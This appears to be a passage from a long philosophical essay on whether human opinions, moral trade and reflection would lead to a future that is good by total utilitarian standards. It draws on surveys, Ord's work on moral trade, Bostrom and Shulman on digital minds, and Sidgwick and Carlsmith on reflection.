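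*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in the United States and China. In the three surveys that asked, between 66 and 70 percent of people said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The median American put the chance at 5 percent. With eight billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight issues by how much priority society should give them, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

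The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the American survey and 40 percent in the Chinese one. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The world has about 8,000 times as many people, so someone who went by the number of deaths and set the threshold for the city at 50 percent would set it for the world below 0.01 percent. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction only from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, and had no detectable effect on how people wanted to divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing present problems.

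In another experiment, some of the 568 participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. Most learned to do it. When the researchers told them to apply the method, they gave extinction no more priority than the untrained participants did. The training did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent.

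These people may have taken the stakes into account. Coleman and colleagues note that some may doubt whether anyone can identify what would reduce the risk, or may think relieving the suffering of people alive now is more urgent. Answers also varied with the question. In a separate American survey that mentioned no competing issues, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. It is unclear which result is closer to what people believe.

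### Creating happy people

Caviola and Greene report that when researchers ask directly, people say it is good to add a new happy person to the world. People also prefer a larger happy population to a smaller one if everyone in both is equally happy. In these simple cases, ordinary opinion agrees with total utilitarianism and disagrees with the philosophers who think that creating happy people has no value in itself. These are judgements rather than wishes, though, and Barnett may be right that people seldom express a strong wish to add conscious beings to the universe.

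People stop agreeing with total utilitarians when the levels of happiness differ. They may prefer a world of 1,000 maximally happy individuals to a world of 100,000 who are half as happy. If we give a maximally happy life a value of 1, the totals are 1,000 and 50,000, so a total utilitarian would rate the second world fifty times as good. People seem to judge by the average. This can also lead them to approve of adding miserable people to a world where everyone is miserable, so long as the newcomers suffer less than those already there. A total utilitarian would say that this only adds suffering. Caviola and Greene add that people attend less to the average when they think more carefully.

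Many people also care about how well-being is distributed. They may accept a lower total if well-being is spread more equally, or if more of it goes to the worst off. Some want wrongdoers to suffer even when nobody benefits.

### Animals and wild places

People give humans a higher moral status than animals, even when the animals have equal or greater mental capacities. Caviola and Greene note that young children do this less than adults, which suggests that part of the attitude is learned. People's behavior is consistent with this attitude. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*.

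In one respect people are more utilitarian about animals than about each other. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives the example of a sick pet in severe pain. Owners have the animal killed for its own good, but society does not do this to a dying person who is too intellectually disabled to understand her treatment. The essay uses a slogan that the philosopher Robert Nozick considered and rejected, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". But most people give an animal's suffering too little weight by utilitarian standards.

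Few people consider the welfare of wild animals when deciding what to do about nature. The essay argues that most wild animals have short, hard lives that end painfully, so destroying a habitat usually reduces suffering in the long run, despite the painful deaths it causes at first. A total utilitarian might dispute this by arguing that enough of those lives are worth living, but she would still decide whether to destroy the habitat by asking how well its inhabitants fare. Most people would probably find that a strange way to decide. Caviola and Greene report that people value biodiversity, beauty and purity for their own sake as well as for their effects on well-being. The essay says that only a tiny number of people care about wild-animal suffering, but that is its author's impression, not a survey result.

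### The experience machine

Nozick also invented a test of whether people care only about how their lives feel. He imagined a machine that gives its user a lifetime of wonderful experiences, none of them real, and asked whether we would plug in. Most people say they would choose real life. This looks like strong evidence against hedonistic utilitarianism as an account of what people want for themselves.

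But when researchers ask people to imagine they are already in such a machine, and that life outside would be different or worse, most say they would stay. Caviola and Greene take this as a sign that people's answers partly reflect a preference for what they have now. People may also value real friendships and achievements without valuing them above everything else.

The experience machine result has limited relevance to futures full of digital minds. A person running on a computer could know what she was, do useful work and have friends as real as she was. Somebody who refused the machine because it would deceive her need not object to such a life.

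### Money and children

People's opinions would matter less if the rich ended up spending most of their money on doing good anyway. They might, because extra luxuries soon add little to a life, so even a weak preference for helping others should take up a larger share of someone's spending as she gets richer.

Forethought's essay tests this against the behaviour of billionaires. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, about 6 percent of that income. Forethought finds very little correlation today between people's wealth and the share they give to charity, and thinks the correlation may even be negative within rich countries. These findings are hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's impression that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to altruism, unless he had in mind pledges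 and bequests, which a yearly figure can miss.

Not all of that 6 percent goes where a utilitarian would send it. In the formula from the previous section, $a$ is the share of resources that go to utilitarian ends and $e$ is the relative efficiency of everything else. Suppose that $e$ is 0.001. The future would then achieve about 6.1 percent of the possible value if all the giving were utilitarian, but 0.7 percent if only a tenth of it were.

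Ordinary donors are no closer to the utilitarian ideal. Kahane and colleagues cite a median gift to charity in the United Kingdom of £168 a year, or 0.6 percent of the median salary of about £27,000. The four most popular causes were children, medical research, animals and hospices. None focused on the developing world, where the money could arguably do the most good.

A total utilitarian might also regret that people have small families. The fertility rate in the United States dropped below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it never had, according to Forethought's essay, the country would now have more than a billion people, about three times its actual population. If the additional people had lives as good as American lives are now, and didn't make other people worse off, total well-being would be far higher. The essay adds that a larger population would have produced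 more scientific research, which would have benefited everybody else.

Both of those conditions are open to dispute. Parents who have small families may see value in another happy child but decide that they can't afford one or would rather have the time. Still, people say in surveys that a new happy life is a good thing, and falling fertility suggests that this judgement has little influence on whether they create one.

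### Which departures are expensive

Even a very common departure from utilitarianism can matter little to a total utilitarian. For example, refusing to push a man off a footbridge to save five others rules out certain means, but a civilisation that never harmed an innocent person could still fill the galaxies with happy people.

Caring more about one's own family can also require few resources. If each of the eight billion people alive today took an entire star for their family, together they would use less than a trillionth of the $10^{22}$ stars within reach. Keeping every forest and ocean on Earth wild would take up even less, although any suffering there would count against it. But leaving every planet around every star untouched would leave almost nothing for other uses. People who say they value untouched nature presumably have Earth in mind, and may have no opinion about lifeless planets.

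An aversion to digital people would reduce total well-being far more. On Bostrom's figures, one star could power $10^{25}$ simulated human minds or support $10^{10}$ biological humans. If the lives were equally good, a civilisation that settled every star but allowed only biological humans would have one part in $10^{15}$ of the well-being it could have had. If it created digital minds but cared about them as little as most people now care about chickens, total well-being could be negative.

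Insensitivity to numbers may be the departure that loses the most value by a total utilitarian's standards, because it removes the motive for creating large populations. Someone who feels that $10^{38}$ happy people are about as good as ten billion has little reason to go beyond ten billion, whereas someone with odd ideas about what makes a life go well might still want as many good lives as possible. People aren't wholly indifferent to numbers, since they do say that more happy lives are better than fewer. But in the experiments on extinction, their priorities hardly changed, even after the researchers had drawn attention to the numbers.

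All of this evidence comes from people answering questions about situations they had never faced, and none of them controlled the resources of a galaxy. The people who eventually do may be few and unrepresentative. The percentages also don't measure how strongly anyone holds a view. Someone who tells a researcher that he would rather nobody created digital people might go to war over it, or he might drop the objection in return for a small personal benefit.

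## Whether trade could recover the loss

Utilitarians could trade with people who dislike the idea of digital minds but would drop the objection for a small payment. Utilitarians may be few, but they care far more than most people about what happens in distant galaxies, and they could offer other people things they want more. *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's essay, compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has only a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he might get most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have the money.

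### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something they consider worth more.

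People on opposite sides of an issue can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. If they both give to Oxfam instead, each thinks the world is better for it.

Ord calls these exchanges pure moral trade because they leave the world better by both parties' moral views. His full definition covers any trade that differences in moral views make possible, so it also includes Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat. She can make either kind of trade without changing anyone's mind about animals.

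Such deals are rare today, mainly because they require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. A contract could help only with the first problem. According to Forethought's essay, advanced AI will probably both make contracts much easier to enforce and find many deals that people would otherwise miss.

### One galaxy for everyone else

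In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what might happen if people told a very powerful AI to do whatever is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism turned out to be the correct morality. The AI might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and devoting the other hundred billion or so galaxies to pleasure.

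Bostrom offered this as a compromise between morality and our own interests. Forethought presents a similar division as a trade between two groups. If most people have common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could build a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way while the minority settled all the other galaxies. Each group would get a future it considered almost as good as possible.

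Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, quantify a compromise of this kind. In their example, digital minds get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. The digital minds could get far more well-being out of resources than humans can, for example because the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten of them for a year. By total utilitarian standards, this split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be over 90 percent as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01 percent would still make them astronomically rich. If 20 billion galaxies are within reach, humans would get two million.

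The mathematician Olle Häggström objected to Bostrom's proposal in a blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice because the same things happen there whether or not humans keep the Milky Way. The Milky Way might support $10^{24}$ thriving beings as a preserve, or $10^{45}$ even happier ones if the AI used it for pleasure. Häggström argues that choosing the preserve would be vastly worse than any wrong ever committed on Earth. Excusing it by pointing to the other galaxies might be like excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

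A total utilitarian who already controlled every galaxy would have to agree with Häggström, because she values the last galaxy as much as the first. But she might have to share to get anything. With a hundred billion galaxies at stake, giving one away is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing all the others by more than one in a hundred billion. In an online discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace 2015), one commenter defended the preserve partly on these grounds. He thought people might be more likely to succeed in building such an AI if they could expect to keep some of their galaxy.

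The deal is harder to keep than to make, because once the utilitarian has the other galaxies, Häggström's argument gives her a reason to take the Milky Way as well. Ord acknowledges that under most theories that judge actions by their consequences, someone should break a deal if nobody could enforce it and her reputation wouldn't suffer. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should hand everything to digital minds that already exist, and let humanity die out if it was no longer useful.

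The other side would therefore want guarantees. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They think special provision for humans could be defensible, much as societies protect minorities whose needs are expensive. But they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent to such an arrangement. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but a proposal to change children's genes to make them do so would be much more controversial.

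Another commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion pointed out that some moral views can't coexist even in separate galaxies. One group might value noble struggle so much that its members experience more suffering than happiness. A total utilitarian could tolerate this in one galaxy out of a hundred billion, since the good elsewhere would far outweigh it, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for such suffering could not.

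### A thousand galaxies

Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. Utilitarians own 10, and other people own 990 but have no use for more than 10. They sell the other 980 to utilitarians, who end up with 990, or 99 percent of the total. In the earlier formula, $V = a + (1-a)e$, this raises $a$, the share of resources that people use for utilitarian ends, from 0.01 to 0.99. The future now achieves at least 99 percent of the possible value, unless the remaining 10 galaxies contain more suffering than happiness.

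The utilitarians would have to offer something other than distant galaxies, because the sellers already have too many. Forethought lists differences between people that could make such a trade possible. Some people may care much more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, or want resources soon while others are willing to wait. They might also want particular things, such as rocky planets to live on or beautiful regions of space. Some may accept risks that others won't, such as that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. For example, a utilitarian who doesn't mind waiting could trade a house by the sea for a galaxy that nobody will reach for a billion years.

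If the sellers bargained together, they could charge a very high price, since utilitarians would give up nearly everything else they own. This would affect how much the sellers gain, but not who gets the galaxies.

Now suppose that some of the other owners also want as many galaxies as they can get, for purposes that a utilitarian considers nearly worthless. They will compete for whatever is on sale. If each buyer gets a share in proportion to the galaxies he already owns, the results are as follows:

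| Galaxies that rivals with unlimited wants own at first | Galaxies that utilitarians end up with |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 990 |
| 10 | 495 |
| 90 | 99 |
| 490 | about 20 |
| 990 | 10 |

In the third case, 900 galaxies belong to people who are content to keep 10 of them, so 890 are for sale. Utilitarians own 10 of the buyers' 100 galaxies, so they get a tenth of the 890, or 89, which brings their total to 99. In the last case nobody wants to sell, so utilitarians keep what they started with.

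A utilitarian's prospects therefore depend less on how many people disagree with her than on how many of those people have unlimited wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess in Forethought's essay is that if one in $N$ people is an altruist, altruists will make up about 10 in $N$ of the people whose preferences are, like a total utilitarian's, approximately linear in resources. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about one person in ten has them. For $N = 100$, altruists would be about 10 percent of the people with linear preferences, and they would end up with about 10 percent of all resources if people own equal amounts and those with linear preferences buy nearly everything.

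Ten percent is ten times the altruists' original share, but a mostly-great future requires at least half. If other uses of resources produce very little value, altruists would have to make up about 5 percent of the population to reach half. They would also have to agree with each other. If only a fifth of them have the right view and the others use their resources for something else, the 10 percent falls to 2 percent.

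MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that the guess is very precise. Few people today have ambitions on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists, so altruists might make up a large share of the competing buyers. But people who become enormously rich, or who reflect at length with the help of advanced AI, may develop unlimited wants that aren't altruistic.

People with linear preferences might still gain from trade if the same resources could serve both their aims. For example, someone who wants to maximize bliss in the universe and someone who wants to maximize wisdom could together create beings with a great deal of both. Forethought doubts that such combinations would usually work, since the best way to produce one good is likely to be very specific and bad at producing the other. Even a perfect combination would only double what each of two equally rich parties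 gets, because each would get full value from the other's half as well as their own.

Similar views may leave less room for trade than different ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who consider worship supremely important but worship different gods, and who don't think anyone can worship both. Each would find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other. Two utilitarians who disagree about which kind of mind is happiest could have the same problem, because they both want all the galaxies.

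### Whether wealth makes people generous

Utilitarians would need to obtain less through trade if wealth made other people more altruistic. Wealth might do this because extra luxuries soon add little to a person's life, while the thousandth person they save benefits as much as the first.

Suppose someone gets $2\sqrt{x}$ units of satisfaction from spending $x$ on herself and $0.01y$ from giving away $y$. The next unit she spends on herself is worth $1/\sqrt{x}$ to her, which falls to 0.01 when $x$ reaches 10,000. She therefore keeps her first 10,000 and gives away everything beyond that. If she has 5,000 she gives nothing, with 20,000 she gives half, and with a million she gives 99 percent. Her preferences are the same in all three cases, but she gives a larger share when she is richer because spending more on herself would satisfy her less than giving.

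The argument fails if she also has a selfish desire that is never satisfied. Suppose she gets $0.02z$ from spending $z$ on copies of herself. Each unit spent on copies gives her 0.02, however many copies there are, while each unit she gives away gives her only 0.01. So she will give nothing away, no matter how rich she becomes.

Forethought gives examples of wants like this. Somebody might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies the way people own collector's items. Others might want more and more shrines to their own image, or a larger galactic art installation than a rival's. Billionaires give modestly today, which suggests that great wealth doesn't reliably make people altruistic, and more advanced technology would give people more ways to spend money on themselves.

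Some of these examples are worse than others for a total utilitarian. If a man fills a galaxy with blissful copies of himself, she counts the well-being of every copy and objects only that another kind of mind might have been happier or needed fewer resources. A galaxy full of shrines is worth nothing to her. Selfish wants that never run out make altruistic spending less likely, but satisfying some of them would produce a lot of well-being.

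Altruists might also become richer than other people by saving more. If an altruist earns 5 percent a year and reinvests all of it, her wealth grows about 131-fold in a century. Someone who earns the same return but spends half of it has about 12 times what he started with. But a patient egoist can save just as much, and if people divide the galaxies soon, nobody will have a century to pull ahead.

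The timing of a deal also matters because people who are not yet rich might happily trade a claim to distant galaxies for comfort and security. Once they have all the comfort they want, they may start wanting the galaxies too. Utilitarians would therefore do better to bargain early, although people who sold early might come to regret it.

### Goods that many people value a little

If people's selfish wants never run out, utilitarians would find it hard to buy galaxies, but people could still cooperate. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that selfish people may also care slightly about the same thing. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Often nobody wants it enough to pay for it alone.

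Imagine 1,000 people with one unit of resources each. Each person values a unit of the shared good, whoever pays for it, at 0.01 of a unit of his own consumption. If everyone spends his unit on himself, each gets a value of 1. If everyone contributes, each gets

$$1000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

Everyone is ten times better off by their own standards, even though each person cares a hundred times more about their own consumption than about the shared good. With fewer than 100 people, the same deal would make everyone worse off. So people's selfishness may not matter much, as long as there are enough of them and they all care a little about the same thing.

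But each person would do even better if the other 999 contributed and he didn't. He would get 9.99 from their contributions and 1 from his own consumption, or 10.99 in total. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes.

A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would void it. If 90 percent is enough, people have some reason to hold back and hope that others sign. Forethought modelled such a contract for the same 1,000 people and found that, when everyone is equally likely to sign, it takes effect only about 33 percent of the time. In a population of 100 million who value the shared good at a thousandth of a percent of their own consumption, the chance is about 0.001 percent, even though each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them.

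Someone who sees such a contract coming might even alter his own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody asks him to pay. Forethought's paper therefore favours taxation, with citizens voting on what to fund. But people might not spend more on shared goods even if coordination made them cheaper. People today seldom give more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. They act more as if they had set aside a fixed share of their income for giving.

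How much a total utilitarian gains from trade depends heavily on what the shared good is. In the surveys described earlier, people say it's good to add a happy person to the world, which suggests that happy lives could be the shared good. But the calculation above assumes that people value the millionth unit of the shared good as much as the first. If their concern for happy lives hardly grows with the number of lives, as the research on large numbers suggests, they will stop contributing while they still have many galaxies left.

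They might also pool their resources for something else. Forethought mentions nature reserves across large parts of space, which it considers worthless, and excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers worse than nothing. A smaller group can also be more attractive to join. If a nationalist values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world, he would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people everywhere, because $100 \times 1$ billion is ten times as much as 10 billion. Human taxpayers might also fund happy humans when other minds could be far happier for the same cost.

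### How the gains could disappear

Moral trade doesn't guarantee a better world even if everyone keeps their promises. Ord notes that a deal could make things worse according to people who took no part in it. Moral trade could also encourage bad behaviour. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering such deals if they thought they were making things worse.

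Threats are more dangerous, because a person who cares about some kind of suffering can be extorted by someone who doesn't care about it but could cause it. If she gives in, she loses resources she could have used to do good. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the suffering happens. Both outcomes are probably worse by her values than if he had never existed.

Even a few executed threats could matter a great deal. Suppose they take up 1 percent of all resources while the rest produce good. If a unit of resources produces as much bad as good, the total is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$ of the maximum. But if the bad from each unit weighs 100 times as much as the good, the total is $0.99 - 1 = -0.01$, and the future is worse than nothing. A total utilitarian doesn't give suffering extra weight, but she could still reach the second result if intense suffering took far fewer resources to produce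 than intense happiness. Forethought thinks it would be worth sacrificing a lot to prevent such threats, though it isn't sure that people could agree on laws that would reliably prevent them.

Trade also requires someone with the right values to have something to trade. If one person in 100 is a utilitarian, a group of ten rulers picked at random has less than a 10 percent chance of including one, while a group of 1,000 almost certainly would. Concentrated power also makes cooperation on shared goods less likely. Forethought gives an example with ten billion people who value copies of themselves five billion times as much as a shared good. If they coordinate, they spend 99 percent of the world's wealth on the shared good, whereas a single ruler with the same preferences spends nothing on it. The comparison can reverse if private wants can be fully satisfied, because a ruler has only one person's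 wants to satisfy before turning to other things.

Finally, a majority could ban what a minority values most. A ban on digital minds, for example, would leave only about one part in $10^{15}$ of the well-being that each star could have supported. Assuming equally good lives, utilitarians who owned 99 percent of the galaxies under such a ban would create about ten trillion times less well-being than they would with 1 percent of the galaxies and no ban. Utilitarians might prevent the ban by trading votes, as Ord says small parties already do when they support a government's bills in return for the policy they care about most. But voters who could pass the ban without giving anything up would have less reason to trade it away, and any government strong enough to tax everyone for a shared good would probably also be strong enough to enforce the ban.

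## Whether reflection would bring people closer to utilitarianism

Voters who would ban digital minds today might drop the idea if they thought about it for long enough. A total utilitarian could therefore argue that the values people would hold after reflection matter more than the present opinions measured in the surveys described earlier. If long, informed reflection made most people roughly utilitarian and they acted on their new views, she could gladly let human values shape the future.

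### Common sense as unconscious utilitarianism

The classic argument that reflection would bring people closer to utilitarianism comes from Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. He thought common-sense morality was already "unconsciously Utilitarian", since everything people call a virtue tends to make somebody happier. He knew this wasn't enough, because an act can produce some happiness without producing the most. So he relied on the many details of ordinary morality that utilitarianism explains.

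People make exceptions to moral rules roughly where following the rules would do harm. When rules conflict, or people disagree about what a rule covers, they argue about the effects on human welfare, even if they consider the rule self-evident. They expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat with secrets to keep. Moral codes also vary with circumstances. In an example Sidgwick borrows from the philosopher Dugald Stewart, people condemn lending at interest where commerce is undeveloped, because lenders there mostly profit from their neighbours' hardship.

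Sidgwick believed that people move towards utilitarianism as they get better at foreseeing consequences and as their sympathy widens. In earlier times, he wrote, people often knew that they were hurting others and felt little concern. He called utilitarianism the "adult and not the germinal form" of morality, and didn't claim that morality began as a calculation about happiness. He also didn't claim that utilitarianism agrees completely with common sense, remarking that if it did, adopting it would make no practical difference.

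### What consistency leaves open

Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, objects that people can care about consequences without caring only about them. Suppose a woman has harmed someone and can now give the same benefit to either her victim or a stranger. A utilitarian would be indifferent. Most people think she should help the victim, even if the stranger would gain somewhat more, unless the stranger's life were at stake. Similarly, they wouldn't kill one person to save five, but they might to save a million. Hurka calls this moderate deontology, the view that people have duties besides doing good, but that a large enough good can outweigh them.

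Sidgwick thought that when two moral principles collide, at least one of them must contain an error. Hurka denies this, following the philosopher W. D. Ross. For example, a man on his way to meet a friend, as he promised, may come upon accident victims. He has a reason to keep his promise and a stronger reason to stop and help. Both reasons are real, and he may owe his friend something for breaking the promise. He would contradict himself only if he said that he ought, all things considered, to do both.

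Suppose the woman counts a benefit to her victim as $k$ times as important as the same benefit to a stranger. If $k = 1$, she chooses as a utilitarian would. If $k = 3$, she gives her victim 10 units of well-being unless she could instead give a stranger more than 30. She can apply either value of $k$ consistently. People could therefore remove every contradiction from common-sense morality without becoming utilitarians, unless they also had a reason to set $k$ at 1.

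Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism from his principle of rational benevolence, which tells each person to regard anyone else's good as much as his own. Hurka replies that the principle is ambiguous. Most people would accept it if it applies only when other things are equal, but that version leaves room for promises and for special duties to victims. If it always overrides other duties, it leads to utilitarianism, but few people find that version obvious, and Sidgwick himself counted general agreement among the tests of a self-evident truth.

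A defender of Sidgwick could say that somebody still has to choose $k$, and that only the effects on happiness can explain why it should be 3 and not 4. That is fair, but Hurka points out that utilitarians have similar trouble. They can't compare pleasures precisely, and it isn't obvious whether they should maximise total or average well-being.

Sidgwick's own reflection didn't lead him to utilitarianism alone, either. He found it just as evident that a person ought to pursue his own greatest good, and he never reconciled the two principles. Since Sidgwick could not settle the question after so long, it is hard to be confident that everyone else would settle it in favour of utilitarianism.

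### What humanity would want if it knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a way to act on reflective values without first working out what they are. In his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would do what people would collectively want if they knew more. A utilitarian could support this if she expected those wishes to be close to her own.

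In his exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt thought that other people who bother to reflect might well end up with views like his own "utilitarian-ish" ones. He predicted substantial convergence among morally thoughtful humans, and notably less between himself and AIs. He also expected human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than they have in the last two thousand, which would make present opinion a poor guide. But he didn't defend this forecast in detail, and it covers only the people who reflect, who would then have to trade with everyone else.

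Both ideas assume that there is something definite a person would want after reflection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) questions this in *On the limits of idealized values*, where he examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. One difficulty is circularity, because you can't say which version of you is ideal without knowing which changes would be improvements, and that already depends on what you value. Another is that different ways of reflecting might produce different selves, with nothing to show which of them has authority over you.

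He imagines a vastly expanded version of himself, then imagines choosing whether to create that being's favourite world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can at least see the appeal of the puppies. He concludes that people can't just try to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions, but have to decide, at least in part, who to become.

Reflection can correct plain mistakes, such as false beliefs about how well wild animals live. Beyond that, what humanity would want after reflection may depend heavily on who chooses how to extrapolate its values.

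A total utilitarian might dislike the result of reflection even if everyone agreed on the method. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's warning that the future could lose almost all its value if it lacked one thing that humans care about. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future without boredom, in which people replay a single highly optimised experience for eternity. That is close to the monoculture that total utilitarianism recommends. If humanity's reflective values match Yudkowsky's, all humans could converge on the same values and a total utilitarian would still think they were wasting most of the universe.

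### Agreement so far

People already agree about a great deal, but this may be weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. Moral theories may agree mainly because people built them to fit the same familiar cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through part of a city, then split and end on opposite sides of it. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor, but they would do very different things with a galaxy.

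Agreement can also come from outside pressure. Forethought's essay describes how the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the United States government, after the church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The essay also models reflection as a random walk. Two people start with the same views, and each takes random steps away from them. If $d(t)$ is how far each can expect to be from the starting point after time $t$, the expected distance between them is

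$$D(t) = \sqrt{2}\,d(t), \qquad d(t) \propto \sqrt{t}$$

People today have reflected very little, and their values may be close together only because no one's values have moved far. After a hundred times as much reflection, their values will be about ten times as far apart.

However, the steps in this model are random by assumption. If good arguments pull people in the same direction, they could start far apart and end up together. Sidgwick thought the history of morality showed such a pull. The abolition of slavery and the spread of civil rights might support his view, though people with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Forethought compares this to an image from Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the sun's reflection form a line on the water pointing straight at them.

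Much moral progress also happened because oppressed groups campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither can happy people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. A total utilitarian has particular reason to worry about both, so even if past progress was genuine, it might not extend to the issues that matter most to her.

### If there is a correct view, and if there isn't

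For MacAskill and Moorhouse, agreement is not enough unless most people with power reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people expect this, including some who don't believe in objective moral truth. Some of them think a near-best future would have quite a good chance even if one person ruled the world.

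MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks, and the truth might draw people's views toward it, which nothing does in the random walk. They agree that convergence is more likely in this case. But because the truth wouldn't depend on what people want, it may be very different from what they want, and could strike most people as alien.

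People might not act on the correct moral view even if reflection would lead them to it. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always brings some motivation not to do it. If so, people who don't want that motivation may avoid the arguments, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can hold a moral belief and not care. People might then accept the correct view and carry on as before, as many people do after agreeing that they ought to give more.

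People may not be interested in what they would think after reflection. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They may suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but they will probably still buy the present. Very capable AI advisers wouldn't necessarily change this, because people could choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now. These are all ways convergence could fail, but they don't show that most people would refuse to follow a good argument. Nobody has tested how people respond to advice from a much wiser version of themselves.

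If antirealism is true, there is no independent truth about which outcomes are better for people to converge on. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another, from my point of view, exactly when I prefer it. People prefer different things, and many of their preferences are about themselves, so they have no reason to converge. On a more sophisticated version, one outcome is better than another, from my point of view, exactly when I would prefer it after ideal reflection. Different people might then agree, but only if reflection led them to the same preferences.

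There could be one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts that there are correct moral views has little reason to think so. If people choose their own methods, they will have to decide how much weight to give intuitions versus simple theories, how to resolve contradictions in what they want, and how much they are willing to change. Forethought calls such open choices "free parameters". The weight $k$ that a person gives to her victim's claims is another. The idea of reflection doesn't imply that everyone would set these parameters the same way.

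### Two hedonists

Even if two people both became hedonistic utilitarians, they would still have to agree on what kinds of brain or machine produce good experience most efficiently, and on which experiences are best. Better science could help with the first question. But if antirealism is true, no fact about the experiences themselves settles which are best.

Forethought cites Derek Parfit's observation that the pleasures of quenching an intense thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Future technology could also allow a vast range of experiences that no one has ever had. Forethought compares two people choosing the same experience as best to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

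The cost of disagreement could be very high. Imagine that everyone becomes a hedonist, but that they divide into ten camps with equal resources, each with its own favourite experience. Each camp thinks the others' favourites produce only a hundredth as much value per unit of resources. By the standards of any one camp, the future then achieves

$$V = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

or 10.9 percent of the possible value. That is the same as if one person in ten were a utilitarian and the others produced value at a hundredth of the utilitarian's rate. Greenblatt himself guessed that two agents who both maximise good experiences could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and maybe more. His hope for human convergence therefore requires humans to agree on much more than hedonism.

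A hedonist might reply that some experiences attract whoever has them and others repel, so reflective people would converge on valuing those that attract most strongly. Forethought answers that people also value experiences that don't attract them, or that other people find unpleasant, such as intense exercise and sad films. This answer isn't decisive, because a hedonist could say that exercise and sad films are good only for the enjoyment or relief they bring.

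She could also take a realist view, on which goodness is a property that people directly notice in their own experience. Two hedonists who tried each other's favourite experiences might then come to agree. But this requires that they can have those experiences, and Forethought suggests that the best ones may be too alien for a human to have while remaining human.

### Who would converge with whom

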